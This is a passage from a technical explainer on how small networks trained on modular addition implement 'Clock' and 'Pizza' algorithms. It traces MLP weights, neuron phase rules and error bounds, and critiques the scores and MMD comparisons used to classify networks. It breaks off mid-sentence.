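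McCracken and colleagues tested this more broadly by varying the learning rate and weight decay. Across these settings, a sum of plain cosines in a and b gave the best fit to the inputs of first-layer neurons in transformers. This is consistent with the 433 neurons with products in the network of Nanda and colleagues, because that count describes the neurons' outputs, after the ReLU, while the 2025 fits describe their inputs.

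In deeper transformers, second-order terms become common after the first layer. McCracken and colleagues found later neurons with plain cosines, with waves in a + b, and with mixtures of the two. But in MLPs with up to four layers, plain cosines fit the inputs of every layer well enough to preserve 100% accuracy. A wave in a + b at the second layer of a transformer is weak evidence about attention because the first layer's ReLU neurons can produce it too, so the first layer is the better place to test whether the heads multiply.

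## Tracing the computation through the MLP weights

If a network's embedding matrix contains clean circles, we can follow a sum through the MLP weight by weight. This takes longer than computing a score, but it shows what each hidden neuron contributes. Zhong and colleagues did this for one of their networks without attention, which adds the two embeddings and passes the result through two hidden layers:

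logits = W_U ReLU(b_2 + W_2 ReLU(b_1 + W_1(E_a + E_b)))

W_1 and W_2 are the weight matrices of the hidden layers, and b_1 and b_2 are the constants that their neurons add.

### Lining up the weights with the circles

The entries of W_1 are hard to interpret on their own because the circles are not aligned with its columns. Zhong's group therefore computed the principal components of the embedding and unembedding matrices. In each matrix, pairs of components formed circles. Every circle in the embedding matrix had a matching circle in the unembedding matrix with the same angle between consecutive numbers, and therefore the same frequency.

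They then rewrote the weights in terms of these components. Multiplying W_1 by a principal direction of the embedding matrix gives how strongly each neuron in the first hidden layer responds to that direction. Multiplying a principal direction of the unembedding matrix by W_2 gives how strongly each of these neurons pushes the output in that direction. Plots of these weights showed that most neurons had sizeable weights on only two input directions and two output directions, which belonged to a pair of partner circles. Nearly every neuron therefore works on a single circle, so we can analyse the circles one at a time.

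The second ReLU, between W_2 and W_U, has little effect because most of its inputs are positive, and a ReLU leaves positive values unchanged. When Zhong and colleagues deleted it, accuracy stayed at 100% and the loss fell slightly, from 6.20 × 10⁻⁷ to 5.89 × 10⁻⁷. Without it, the logits are a constant plus W_U W_2 times the output of the first hidden layer, so only one nonlinearity is left to explain. This check is worth repeating on any network with several hidden layers. If deleting a ReLU raises the loss, that layer does part of the computation and the trace has to include it.

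### The 44 neurons of one circle

For the first circle, 44 neurons have input weights above 0.1 in absolute value. Let x and y be the coordinates of the summed embeddings on this circle. The first neuron in the list computes ReLU(0.530x − 1.135y + 0.253), and its weight on the first output direction is 1.326. Multiplying each neuron's value by its output weight and adding all 44 products gives a function f(x, y). On the unit circle, where x = cos t and y = sin t, Zhong and colleagues found that

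f(cos t, sin t) ≈ 8 cos(2t + 2).

The neurons double the angle t = w_k(a+b)/2. Restoring the length of the summed embeddings gives an output of about 8 |cos(w_k(a−b)/2)| cos(w_k(a+b) + 2), which is the Pizza formula with a constant phase shift. The shift doesn't matter because principal component analysis can return a circle in any rotation. The eight-neuron version works the same way, using |cos t| − |sin t| to approximate cos 2t, but here there are more terms and the fit is better.

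The published weights also follow a simple rule that the 2023 paper does not mention. We can convert each neuron's two input weights into a length r and a direction θ, so that its input on the unit circle is r cos(t − θ) plus a constant. Its output weight is then close to

r cos(2θ + 2).

For the first neuron, r is 1.25 and θ is −65 degrees, which gives 1.21, compared with the actual value of 1.33. The rule is off by less than 0.14 for all 44 neurons and explains over 99% of the variance in their output weights. The directions cover the whole circle, with 10 to 12 neurons in each quarter and no gap wider than 21 degrees.

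The linear halves of the ReLUs have to cancel, and they nearly do. Over all the neurons, the products of the output weights and the x weights sum to 0.04, and the products of the output weights and the y weights sum to 0.07, although individual products reach 1.8.

### Neurons as sample points of an integral

Yip and colleagues explained in 2024 why such an arrangement doubles the angle. They analysed one-layer transformers with constant attention, again at p = 59. Their main network uses frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22. For most of its neurons, a single frequency accounts for more than 96% of the variance in the inputs and more than 98% of the variance in the output weights. They grouped the neurons by this frequency into frequency clusters.

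Each neuron also has an input phase φ and an output phase ψ, which are the shifts of its cosine waves. In every cluster, ψ was almost exactly 2φ, with an R² above 0.99 at frequency 12.

Write s for the half-angle w_k(a+b)/2. Leaving out the Pizza factor and the neuron's overall strength, a neuron with phase φ adds ReLU(cos(s + φ)) cos(w_k c + 2φ) to the logit for c. With many neurons whose phases cover the circle, the sum over neurons approximates an integral over φ:

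∫ ReLU(cos(s + φ)) cos(w_k c + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(w_k(a+b−c)),

taken over a full turn. To see why, replace s + φ by θ. The second cosine becomes cos(2θ − w_k(a+b−c)), which splits into a cos 2θ part and a sin 2θ part. ReLU(cos θ) has the same value at θ and −θ, so the sine part cancels. What remains is cos(w_k(a+b−c)) times the integral of cos θ cos 2θ from −90 to 90 degrees, which is 2/3. A midpoint on the other side of the centre changes s by half a turn, and 2φ then changes by a full turn, so the answer stays the same.

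We can picture each neuron as a rectangle under a curve. Its phase sets the rectangle's position, the curve's value at that phase sets the height, and the neuron's strength sets the width. Adding the neurons' outputs therefore estimates the area under the curve by numerical integration. The formula also works for the 2023 network, where the 44 neurons' lengths give a predicted wave height of 7.6, close to the 8 that Zhong and colleagues found.

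### The error bound

This account gives a much shorter description of the MLP. Checking directly what the MLP does requires running all 3,481 input pairs through it, with a full matrix multiplication for each. Yip's group wanted a guarantee for all inputs using an amount of computation that grows only in proportion to the number of weights.

They first set aside the linear half of each ReLU, since it integrates to zero at the neuron's main frequency. (One of their appendices prints the integrals for the two halves the wrong way round.) The other half gives the function

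h(φ) = |cos(s + φ)| cos(w_k c + 2φ).

The slope of h is never steeper than 2, so a rectangle that has the right height at its neuron's phase is wrong by at most 2d at a distance d from that phase. Adding up these maximum errors gives a bound that depends only on the rectangles' positions and widths, not on a, b or c, so one calculation covers every input. A second term allows for neurons whose output phase is not exactly 2φ. Because h repeats every half turn, the researchers folded all the phases onto half a circle, which makes the rectangles narrower.

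The table gives both the bound and the actual error, found by trying every input. Both are given as fractions of the integral's average size, so a value below 1 means the approximation is better than predicting zero.

| Frequency | 12 | 18 | 21 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual error | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Guaranteed bound | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

The bound is 10 to 16 times larger than the actual error because it adds up errors that mostly cancel. Part of the excess comes from unevenly spaced phases. At frequency 12, the gaps between neighbouring phases average 0.054 radians with a standard deviation of 0.049, about as irregular as if the phases were placed at random. The same number of evenly spaced neurons with exactly doubled phases would have given a bound of 0.2 or less. Splitting the ReLU into two halves also matters. At frequency 12, the bound for the whole ReLU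 is 0.55, which exceeds the average integral of 0.42 and so guarantees nothing.

The bound covers the integral at each frequency but not the final logits, so it does not prove that the network adds correctly. Yip and colleagues leave to later work a bound that includes every term in the logits.

They also trained 150 more networks from other random seeds. In 100 of the 151 networks, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and its output, and in another 27, fewer than ten neurons had different ones. They continued with the first 100, and in 78 of them 2φ predicted ψ with an R² above 0.9 at every key frequency. The 100 networks contain 358 frequency clusters, and in 82% of the clusters all the actual errors were below 0.1. The numerical integration account therefore describes most of these networks well, but a sizeable minority deviate from it somewhere.

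In these networks, the linear half passes the neurons' weaker wave at double frequency to the logits, where it produces the accompanying pizza. The phase of this wave is about 2φ + π, and the extra π causes the minus sign in that formula. One layer of ReLUs therefore computes the Pizza with its absolute value half and the correction to it with its linear half.

### Reading the phases from the weights

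McCracken and colleagues give a general definition that covers these cases. A simple neuron's input before the nonlinearity is one cosine in a plus one cosine in b, at the same frequency:

cos(w_k a + φL) + cos(w_k b + φR)

The neuron's weight on the logit for c is proportional to cos(w_k c + ψ), and the definition requires ψ = φL + φR. When both inputs go through the same weights, φL and φR are the same phase φ, so ψ = 2φ.

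To read the phases of a particular neuron, we first compute its weight on each input number. In a network that adds its embeddings, this is the neuron's entry in W_1 E_a for each a from 0 to 58. In a transformer with constant attention it is the entry in W_in W E_a, where W is the sum of the heads' matrices. If the network gives its answer at the position of b, the skip connection adds W_in E_b to the weights for b. Call the resulting 59 numbers g(0) to g(58). At the neuron's strongest frequency k, compute

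A = Σ g(a) cos(w_k a) and B = Σ g(a) sin(w_k a).

The phase is the angle whose cosine is proportional to A and whose sine is proportional to −B, or atan2(−B, A) in most programming languages. The weights for b give φR in the same way, and the neuron's 59 weights on the candidate answers give ψ. All three calculations must use the same k, because switching from k to p − k reverses the sign of a phase.

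On a clock face with k = 1, a neuron with φL = φR = 30 degrees has input cosines that both peak at 11 o'clock, because 11 o'clock is at 330 degrees and 330 + 30 is a full turn. The rule sets ψ to 60 degrees, so the output cosine peaks at 10, which is 11 + 11 modulo 12. If φR were 90 degrees instead, the cosine in b would peak at 9, ψ would be 120 degrees, and the output would peak at 8, which is 11 + 9 modulo 12. A simple neuron thus responds most strongly to one particular pair of numbers and raises the logit of their sum the most.

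The last step is to compute ψ − φL − φR for every neuron and check whether the results lie near zero. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* tracks the absolute value of the sine of this difference during training. That measure is also zero when the difference is half a turn, in which case the neuron would lower the correct answer's logit, so plotting the difference itself is safer.

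### Networks that add and networks that concatenate

The February 2026 paper *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* tested the rule in networks that add their inputs. In its main network, which has 512 ReLU neurons and learns addition modulo 23, every neuron's ψ was almost exactly 2φ. Within each frequency cluster, the phases covered the circle evenly, as shown by averages close to zero for the cosines and sines of φ, 2φ, 3φ and 4φ. The neurons' strengths were also nearly equal.

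Replacing the ReLU by x² makes it easy to see why the even coverage matters. The contribution of one neuron to the logit for c is then proportional to

cos²(w_k(a−b)/2) · [cos(w_k(a+b−c)) + 2 cos(w_k c + 2φ) + cos(w_k(a+b+c) + 4φ)].

Only the first term in the bracket points to the right answer. The other two depend on φ and cancel when 2φ and 4φ average out over the cluster.

The researchers replaced the ReLU in a trained network without changing its weights. Accuracy stayed at 100% with |x|, x², x⁴ or eˣ, but dropped to 4.1% with x and 3.6% with x³, about what guessing gives at p = 23. The network therefore needs a nonlinearity with an even part, meaning a component that treats x and −x alike, but which one hardly matters. We can't tell from the weights alone whether such a network takes absolute values or squares, so we have to look at the activation function.

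In a network with separate weights for a and b, each neuron has two input phases. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, trained 1,024 neurons with the activation x² on addition modulo 15. Each neuron's output phase was the sum of its input phases, which were independent and uniform around the circle. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, found the same rule with GeLU at p = 113 in neurons with a clear dominant frequency, even though a tenth of the training examples had random labels. Weight decay shrinks most of the other neurons towards zero, so it makes sense to drop neurons with tiny weights before checking phases.

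| Network | Modulus | Activation | How the inputs enter | Phase rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | 59 | ReLU | Added | Output weights follow 2θ plus a constant |
| Yip and colleagues | 59 | ReLU | Added | ψ ≈ 2φ |
| *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* | 23 | ReLU | Added | ψ = 2φ |
| He and colleagues | 15 | x² | Separate weights | ψ = φL + φR |
| Wang and colleagues | 113 | GeLU | Separate weights | ψ = φL + φR |

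The difference φL − φR separates Pizza-like logits from Clock-like ones, because the Pizza factor averages out when this difference is spread evenly within a cluster. The sum rule holds in both kinds of network, so it cannot distinguish the two.

The two kinds of network should also differ in their wrong answers. If a network squares the sum of its inputs and uses all frequencies equally, the leftover factor cos²(w_k(a−b)/2) creates two extra peaks in the logits, at 2a and 2b, half as high as the peak at a + b. For 8 + 6 modulo 23, the main peak is at 14 and the extra ones are at 16 and 12. He and colleagues give the same formula for their networks with separate weights. That formula is hard to reconcile with the phases they report, because the terms that produce the extra peaks contain φL − φR and average to zero when the two phases are independent.

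### What a Clock should show

In an ideal Clock, attention has already added the angles before the MLP, so each neuron receives cos(w_k(a+b) + φ) instead of two separate cosines. No doubling is necessary, and the output phase should equal φ:

∫ ReLU(cos(w_k(a+b) + φ)) cos(w_k c + φ) dφ = (π/2) cos(w_k(a+b−c))

The activation swap should then give the opposite result in an ideal Clock. Replacing the ReLU with x would leave the network working, because its neurons only pass the wave along. Replacing it with |x| would break the network, because the absolute value doubles a frequency that was already correct. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* reports the swap only for networks that add their inputs, where we would expect the Pizza result.

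With trainable attention, we cannot read φL and φR from the weights alone, because the attention weight on a changes with b. We have to run the network on all pairs (a, b), record each neuron's input in a 59 × 59 table, and fit waves in a, b, a + b and a − b at the neuron's frequency. A Pizza neuron's input contains only the waves in a and b, and an ideal Clock neuron's input contains only the wave in a + b.

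Real neurons can have all of these. If the wave in a + b has the same phase as the output weights, the linear half of the ReLU passes it to the logits with no Pizza factor, while the absolute value half doubles the angle of the plain waves. Running the network once with x/2 and once with |x|/2 in place of the ReLU would show how much each half contributes. High accuracy with x/2 would not prove a Clock, because an accompanying pizza also uses the linear half. A table of correct logits would distinguish the two, since only the accompanying pizza's correct logit changes with a − b.

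### How well simple neurons fit, layer by layer

McCracken and colleagues tested the simple neuron model by fitting sine waves to the neurons' inputs, replacing the real inputs with the fitted waves, and checking whether the network still got every sum right. This is stricter than reporting a good fit, since a small misfit could still change the answer.

In narrow networks with one hidden layer, neurons often have a second frequency, which becomes weaker as the layer gets wider. In very wide layers, up to 2,048 neurons, a few neurons learn a wave with a half-integer frequency. A Fourier transform over integer frequencies only spreads this wave across many of them, so a neuron that appears to mix frequencies may have a single clean wave.

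MLPs passed this test in every layer, although the fit for their later layers includes one pair of sines for each frequency in the first layer. Transformers passed it with plain cosines only in the first layer. Their later layers also contain waves in a + b, and there neither form alone preserved full accuracy, but a combination did.

The proportion of neurons in later layers that fit plain cosines best depends on the training settings. In two-layer transformers, almost all second-layer neurons do so at some learning rates and weight decays, but those settings cover only a small part of the range McCracken and colleagues tried.

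### A neuron that does not settle on one frequency

All of these readings assume that each neuron has one dominant frequency. Two of the 2026 papers explain why training usually produces this. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* shows that, when the initial weights are small, all frequencies in a neuron grow together, and the one with the largest initial weights and the smallest initial mismatch between ψ and 2φ outgrows the others. He et al. prove that, with the activation x² and a simplified loss that is valid while the logits are small, a randomly initialized neuron ends up with a single frequency with probability 1.

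*A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (Memana, August 2026) showed that a ReLU neuron need not become Fourier-aligned. It uses a network with one hidden neuron, trained on the full addition table without weight decay. The neuron's initial weights make it active for only one input pair, 0 + 0, and its output weight for the answer 0 is lower than its output weights for all other answers. Any activity therefore lowers the right answer's logit relative to the rest, so training reduces the activity until it reaches zero. The neuron is then off for every input, so its gradient is zero and its weights stop changing.

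The final weights are the same for every number except 0. This single spike contains all frequencies equally, so each has a share of 2/(p − 1), or 3.4% at p = 59. The result holds for every prime p ≥ 5 and for a region of starting weights around the example, so random initialization produces it with nonzero probability. An appendix, which Memana developed with the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol, adds a neuron that stays active for one pair, memorizes its answer and ends with the same flat spectrum.

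The counterexample is narrow. One neuron cannot learn the addition table, and Memana does not cover weight decay, the Adam optimizer or training on small batches. It does not contradict the proof for x², because a squaring neuron has no range of inputs where it switches off. But it is a reason to examine the neurons that fail the single-frequency test before counting them as evidence against a Clock or a Pizza. A neuron that outputs zero for all 3,481 pairs contributes nothing to the answer, so we can leave it out. A neuron with a flat spectrum that is active for only a few pairs has probably memorized them.

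## How reliable the tests are across many trained networks

Zhong and colleagues based gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance on what they saw in Models A and B, then used the two scores to label many other networks without an independent way to check the labels. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (ICLR 2026) computed both scores for a large new set of networks and concluded that neither score always distinguishes constant attention from trainable attention. Their tables support that conclusion much better for distance irrelevance than for gradient symmetricity.

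### The re-evaluation

The researchers trained four designs at p = 59. Two were MLPs, one adding the embeddings of a and b and the other concatenating them. The other two were transformers, one with constant attention and one with trainable attention.

They computed gradient symmetricity over all 59³ = 205,379 triples (a, b, c), whereas Zhong and colleagues used 100 random ones. (The paper misprints the total as 205,370.) This removes the sampling error, which was already small. With 100 triples, the typical error for a network whose true score is at the 0.98 cut-off is at most 0.02, because an average that high leaves little room for low values. An ideal Clock's score is far from the cut-off, so the full count matters mainly for networks close to it.

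MLPs that add their inputs and MLPs that concatenate them scored at nearly opposite extremes. The first had high gradient symmetricity and low distance irrelevance, and the second had the reverse. Transformers with trainable attention covered a wide range in between and overlapped substantially with constant-attention ones. Gradient symmetricity separated the two kinds of transformer better than distance irrelevance did, but both measures had exceptions.

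The paper doesn't report how many networks are in the plot of the two scores. For a different experiment, the main text describes 703 networks drawn from the four designs, while an appendix describes 703 of each, or 2,812 in total. The appendix is more likely to be right, since 703 is not divisible by four. The paper also doesn't report how many networks fall on the wrong side of a cut-off, so it shows that the designs overlap but gives no error rate.

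### What the scores respond to

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues infer from the two extremes that the scores only detect whether a neuron's phases φL and φR differ. Of the two MLP designs, only the concatenating one allows the phases to differ.

A simple case shows how far phases alone can move the scores. Take a concatenating network whose neurons square their input, with φL and φR spread evenly and independently and with output phase φL + φR. Squaring a neuron's input gives a term in a alone, a term in b alone and the product

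2 cos(w_k a + φL) cos(w_k b + φR).

When we add up the whole frequency cluster, the terms that depend only on a or only on b cancel, and the products sum to a multiple of cos(w_k(a+b−c)), the Clock's logit. The same cancellation happens if we move the embeddings slightly off their circles, so the gradients match the Clock's too. This network therefore has a gradient symmetricity of 0 and a constant logit for the correct answer, exactly like an ideal Clock, although it has no attention head to do the multiplication.

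One problem with this inference is that the two scores respond to different properties of the phases. The Pizza with the quarter turn scores 0 on both, because distance irrelevance rises only when the phase difference varies from neuron to neuron.

Second, attention heads that multiply their inputs can also lower gradient symmetricity, and they give some neurons a wave in a + b that has no separate φL and φR. The MLP results show that phases can move a network from one extreme to the other, but they don't rule out a contribution from attention.

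The paper attributes the wide range of scores among the trainable-attention networks to how well the learned frequencies "intersect" (which probably means how well they cover each other's weak spots) and how far the neurons' activity moves from the line φL = φR. It does not measure how much either factor contributes. One could test this by measuring the phase differences in each network and checking how well they predict its scores.

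### How far apart the designs are

To compare the designs, the researchers used the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two sets of measurements that Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012) developed in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*. It requires a measure of similarity between two values, called a kernel. The Gaussian kernel equals 1 for identical values and falls towards 0 as they move apart:

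k(x, y) = exp(−(x − y)² / 2σ²)

The bandwidth σ sets how quickly it falls. If x and x′ are scores of two networks from one design, and y and y′ are scores of two networks from another, then

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y).

If the average similarity is 0.9 between networks of the same design and 0.6 between networks of different designs, MMD² is 0.9 + 0.9 − 2 × 0.6 = 0.6, so the MMD is about 0.77. The MMD is 0 when the two distributions are identical and can't exceed about 1.41.

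These are the distances between the designs, based on each network's average score:

| Designs compared | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
|---|---|---|
| Constant and trainable attention | 0.77 | 0.21 |
| Added inputs and constant attention | 1.28 | 0.77 |
| Added inputs and trainable attention | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| Added and concatenated inputs | 1.38 | 1.25 |
| Concatenated inputs and constant attention | 1.38 | 1.24 |
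| Concatenated inputs and trainable attention | 1.26 | 1.11 |

The paper concludes that the two attention designs are "very close to each other under all metrics". This fits the value of 0.21 but not 0.77, which the paper's table labels an extremely strong difference.

If the scores of the two attention designs followed bell curves of equal width, gradient symmetricity's MMD of 0.77 would put the centres about 2.1 standard deviations apart, and the best single cut-off would assign about 85% of networks to the right design. Distance irrelevance's MMD of 0.21 would put the centres about half a standard deviation apart, and the best cut-off would get about 60% right, compared with 50% for guessing. (If the tables give MMD² instead, the figures are about 90% and 71%.) The real distributions have different shapes, so these percentages are only a rough guide. Still, gradient symmetricity seems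 to separate the designs well as groups but misclassify a sizeable minority of individual networks, while distance irrelevance seems to hardly separate the designs at all.

The p-values in the paper come from a permutation test, which shuffles the design labels many times and counts how often the shuffled groups differ at least as much as the real ones. All of them are at most one in a million, even for the distance of 0.21, but with many networks the test can detect a difference between two groups that is far too small to tell which group a single network belongs to.

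### Why a large distance can come from nearly equal scores

In the table, constant attention is farther from added inputs than trainable attention is on both scores, which seems to contradict the paper's statement that it is closer. The paper also concludes from these distances that both kinds of transformer are far from adding their inputs as vectors, although a heading in its main text describes them and the adding MLP as nearly the same.

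The choice of bandwidth probably explains this. According to *Generative Models and Model Criticism via Optimized Maximum Mean Discrepancy* (2016), the most common practice is to set the bandwidth σ to the median distance between all pairs of values in the pooled groups. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues describe this choice for their other MMD tables and presumably used it here too. If so, the bandwidth changes with every pair of designs, and the MMD doesn't reflect the absolute size of the gap.

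For example, every MLP that adds its inputs has a gradient symmetricity of exactly 1. The MMD between these networks and a group that scores between 0.98 and 0.99 is the same as for a group that scores between 0.8 and 0.9 in the same pattern, because all the distances are ten times larger and so is σ. A group can therefore be easy to tell apart from the adding MLPs even when its gradients are almost perfectly symmetric. We need the scores themselves, not just the distance of 1.28, to show that constant-attention networks do something other than add.

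### Different training settings

The re-evaluation changed the training settings as well as the design. The trainable-attention networks had three times the learning rate and 25 times the weight decay of the constant-attention networks, and the MLPs had a third combination. Weight decay affects which circles survive training and how large the attention weights can grow, so some of the differences in the table may come from the settings.

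The re-evaluation also trained its networks differently from those of 2023. It used 90% of the pairs instead of 80%, in batches of 59 instead of all at once. Zhong and colleagues used the AdamW optimizer, which applies weight decay separately from the gradient, while the re-evaluation used Adam with a weight penalty. This difference can matter. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Adam with the penalty in the gradient left about a third of the neurons in a layer nearly unused, while AdamW networks used their neurons much more evenly. The overlap in the new networks is therefore only indirect evidence about how often the 2023 labels were wrong.

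### Cut-offs and filters

Even with perfect measurements, a network's label depends on the chosen threshold. For distance irrelevance, the 2023 study uses 0.4 in its text and 0.6 in its main plot, without justifying either. If all rows of the logit table have the same variance, a score of 0.4 means that a − b accounts for 84% of the variance in the correct logits, and 0.6 means it accounts for 64%.

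*Grokking Can Be Steered* adopted the 0.6 cut-off, but its networks don't show whether it is a good one for transformers. They all concatenate their inputs, the design that also produced high scores in the re-evaluation, and none scored near 0.6.

The 98% cut-off for gradient symmetricity is strict enough to mislabel a constant-attention network. The skip connection keeps Model A's score slightly below 1. If the gradient through the skip connection were at right angles to the gradient through the sum and a little more than a fifth as long, the score would drop below 98% and the network would count as a Clock, although its attention heads cannot multiply anything.

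Zhong and colleagues used logistic regression to draw their boundaries from labels based on these cut-offs. The boundaries show how the scores change with attention rate and width, but not whether the labels are right.

Any error rate measured on the 2023 networks would apply only to those that passed the circularity filter. Zhong and colleagues say that most of these circular networks have either low gradient symmetricity or low distance irrelevance, but they don't report how many have neither and so lack a clear label.

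### No independent answer to check against

Neither study had networks whose algorithm the researchers knew before testing, so a network's design has to serve as a proxy for its algorithm. Constant attention is taken to indicate Pizza, and trainable attention to indicate Clock.

The assumption that a network's design determines its algorithm can fail. The transformer of width 1,024 had ordinary attention but scored as a Pizza on both tests. Either both tests misclassified it, or a network with ordinary attention learned the Pizza. Zhong and colleagues chose the second interpretation, but the scores can't justify that choice because their reliability is what we are trying to check.

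The re-evaluation has a similar difficulty. It describes the overlap between the attention designs as a failure of the metrics, which assumes that the designs run different algorithms, but the paper argues that they run the same one. If they do, a good test should give them the same result, so the overlap is not a failure, and we would instead need to explain why gradient symmetricity separates them as well as it does. If the designs run different algorithms, the overlap could come from errors in the tests or from networks that learned the algorithm we associate with the other design.

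### What a proper check would need

*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) is a collection of 86 transformers with known internal computations for testing interpretability methods. One way to get such networks is to compile a program directly into a transformer's weights with a tool called Tracr, but most of the resulting weights and activations are zero, unlike those of trained networks.

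The other way is to train a network to follow a given program. The researchers assign each step of the program to a part of the network. During training, they run the network on one input, replace the activations of one part with those from another input, and train it to give the same answer as the program after the corresponding swap. They also swap activations in parts with no assigned step and penalize any change in the output, which keeps the network from doing part of the computation there. Gupta and colleagues found that the weights of these networks looked more like those of ordinarily trained networks than the weights of Tracr's networks did.

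We could apply this to modular addition by specifying what the attention layer should output. In a Clock, the output should depend only on a + b, so on a clock face, replacing the attention output for 1 + 1 with that for 0 + 2 should leave every logit unchanged. In a Pizza, the same swap should multiply the correct logit by 0.87, because the midpoint of 0 and 2 is closer to the centre than 1 is. For the Pizza, we could also set the weights by hand, using the eight-neuron circuit for each circle.

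Such a collection should include the cases that are likely to fool the tests:

- Pizzas with accompanying pizzas strong enough to hide most of the dependence on a − b
- Pizzas that turn one input by a quarter turn
- networks that square the midpoint's coordinates
- hybrids with a known number of Clock and Pizza circles
- concatenating networks with evenly spread phases

The last two also require deciding which label is correct, because a concatenating network can produce the Clock's logits without the Clock's attention step.

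We should report two error rates for each test, the share of Clocks that it labels Pizza and the share of Pizzas that it labels Clock. We should set the cut-offs on one group of networks and measure the errors on another, since a cut-off usually makes fewer errors on the networks used to choose it. The second group has to be fairly large, because a test that makes no mistakes on 100 Clocks could still have a true error rate on Clocks as high as 3%, at the 95% confidence level.

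How much we can trust a label also depends on how common each algorithm is. Suppose 5% of the networks with ordinary attention are Pizzas, and a test finds all of them but also labels 5% of the Clocks as Pizza. Among 1,000 networks, it would identify 50 Pizzas and mislabel about 48 Clocks, so only about half of the networks labeled Pizza would be Pizzas.

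## Whether the two labels name different algorithms

Sorting networks into Clocks and Pizzas only makes sense if the two are different algorithms. Zhong and colleagues argued in 2023 that they are. Two papers from 2025, which share most of their authors, argue that both kinds of network run the same algorithm. The two sides agree on most of the measurements and disagree mainly about how much two networks must have in common to count as running the same algorithm.

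### The case for two algorithms

In the 2023 account, Clock and Pizza differ in the operation they need, in their logits and in how they respond to circle isolation.

The Clock multiplies coordinates of the two embeddings, while the Pizza only takes absolute values of their sum. As a result, a Pizza that uses a single circle can't add every pair of numbers correctly. A clock face has 144 ordered pairs, and the Clock adds all of them correctly. The 12 pairs of opposite numbers share a midpoint, so the Pizza must give them all the same answer, which is right for at most two of them. The Pizza therefore gets at most 134 of the 144 pairs right, whatever its later layers do.

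The Clock and Pizza logits differ by the factor |cos(w_k(a−b)/2)|, and Model A's isolated circles fit the formula with this factor much better than the one without it.

Isolating a circle gives the strongest evidence because it changes the networks instead of only describing them. When Zhong and colleagues deleted all but one circle, Model A failed completely at certain values of a − b, while Model B's accuracy did not depend on a − b. Anyone who thinks the two networks run the same algorithm has to explain this difference.

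### One template for both networks

McCracken and colleagues accept that the circuits can differ, but they treat an algorithm as a general template that allows different implementations. They compare this to breadth-first search, which a programmer can write with either a queue or a linked list. Their proposed template for modular addition is an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem.

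The theorem concerns a modulus that is a product of numbers without common factors, such as 12 = 3 × 4. Any number from 0 to 11 is then determined by its remainders on division by 3 and by 4. To add 8 and 6 modulo 12, we can add their remainders separately. Dividing by 3 leaves 2 and 0, which add up to 2, and dividing by 4 leaves 0 and 2, which also add up to 2. The numbers that leave 2 on division by 3 are 2, 5, 8 and 11, and those that leave 2 on division by 4 are 2, 6 and 10. Only 2 is in both lists, so the answer is 2. Each list is a coset, a set of numbers with the same remainder.

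Two circles together can determine an answer that neither determines alone. At frequency 4, the 12 numbers on a clock face fall on three points, one for each remainder on division by 3. At frequency 3, they fall on four points. For 8 + 6, adding the two circles' Clock logits gives the correct answer, 2, a total of 2 and every other answer at most 1.

A prime modulus such as 59 has no such cosets, because every circle has 59 separate points. But neighbours on a circle still get nearly the same logit, and McCracken and colleagues call a run of neighbours an approximate coset. The step between neighbours is the number d for which k × d is one more or one less than a multiple of 59. At frequency 17 the step is 7, since 17 × 7 = 119 = 2 × 59 + 1, and at frequency 44 it is 4, since 44 × 4 = 176 = 3 × 59 − 1. For the sum 30 + 4 = 34, Model A's three main circles give these approximate cosets:

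| Frequency | Step between neighbours | Answers within two steps of 34 |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 7 | 20, 27, 34, 41, 48 |
| 3 | 20 | 53, 14, 34, 54, 15 |
| 44 | 4 | 26, 30, 34, 38, 42 |

Each circle barely separates the five answers in its row, whose ideal logits are within 2.3% of one another. Only 34 appears in more than one row, so adding the circles' logits distinguishes it from the other answers.

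McCracken and colleagues also estimate how many circles this takes. They model the logit for c as the sum of cos(w_k(a+b−c)) over m random frequencies. With probability at least ρ, the right answer leads every other by more than δm if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1),

where n is the modulus. For ρ = ½ and δ ≈ 0.156, this becomes m > ln n. At n = 59, ln n is about 4.1, so five random circles have at least an even chance of giving a lead above 0.78. The derivation replaces each cosine with a parabola, so the bound is an estimate.

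The number of frequencies in trained networks grows roughly like the logarithm of the modulus. McCracken and colleagues checked this for transformers with both kinds of attention at moduli from 7 to 4,013, and for MLPs up to 4,999. In their workshop paper, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues report nearly identical constants for the two kinds of attention.

There is less evidence that networks tend to learn exact cosets where they exist. At modulus 66, all designs learned frequencies that give exact cosets more often than other frequencies. But at modulus 91 = 7 × 13, MLPs trained from 100,000 random seeds learned all frequencies about equally often, as they did at the prime modulus 89.

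### What the template leaves out

The estimate is based on the Clock's ideal logit with equally strong circles. In a Pizza, each circle has its own factor, which changes with a − b. For a − b = 26, three ideal Pizza circles with Model A's frequencies give a lead of only 0.07, far below what three equally strong Clock circles give. The bound therefore does not apply to Pizza networks unless it is changed to include these factors and hold for every a − b.

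The idea of an approximate coset is also very broad. Any cosine is positive on 29 or 30 neighbouring numbers out of 59, when the numbers are ordered as they lie on its circle. McCracken and colleagues note in their proof that every sinusoidal neuron satisfies their theorem that neurons activate on approximate cosets. The theorem therefore adds little to the finding that neurons compute cosines.

The template excludes networks that have memorized the addition table. Strictly, it also excludes one-hidden-layer networks without an embedding matrix, since these learn nearly every frequency. But Clock and Pizza both add up cosine-shaped logits from a few circles, so the template fits both by design, and fitting it doesn't show whether they differ in anything else.

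### The disc and the torus

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues make a more specific claim, about the inputs that the hidden neurons receive. They assume simple neurons, whose input is one cosine in a plus one cosine in b. With u = w_k a and v = w_k b, that input is

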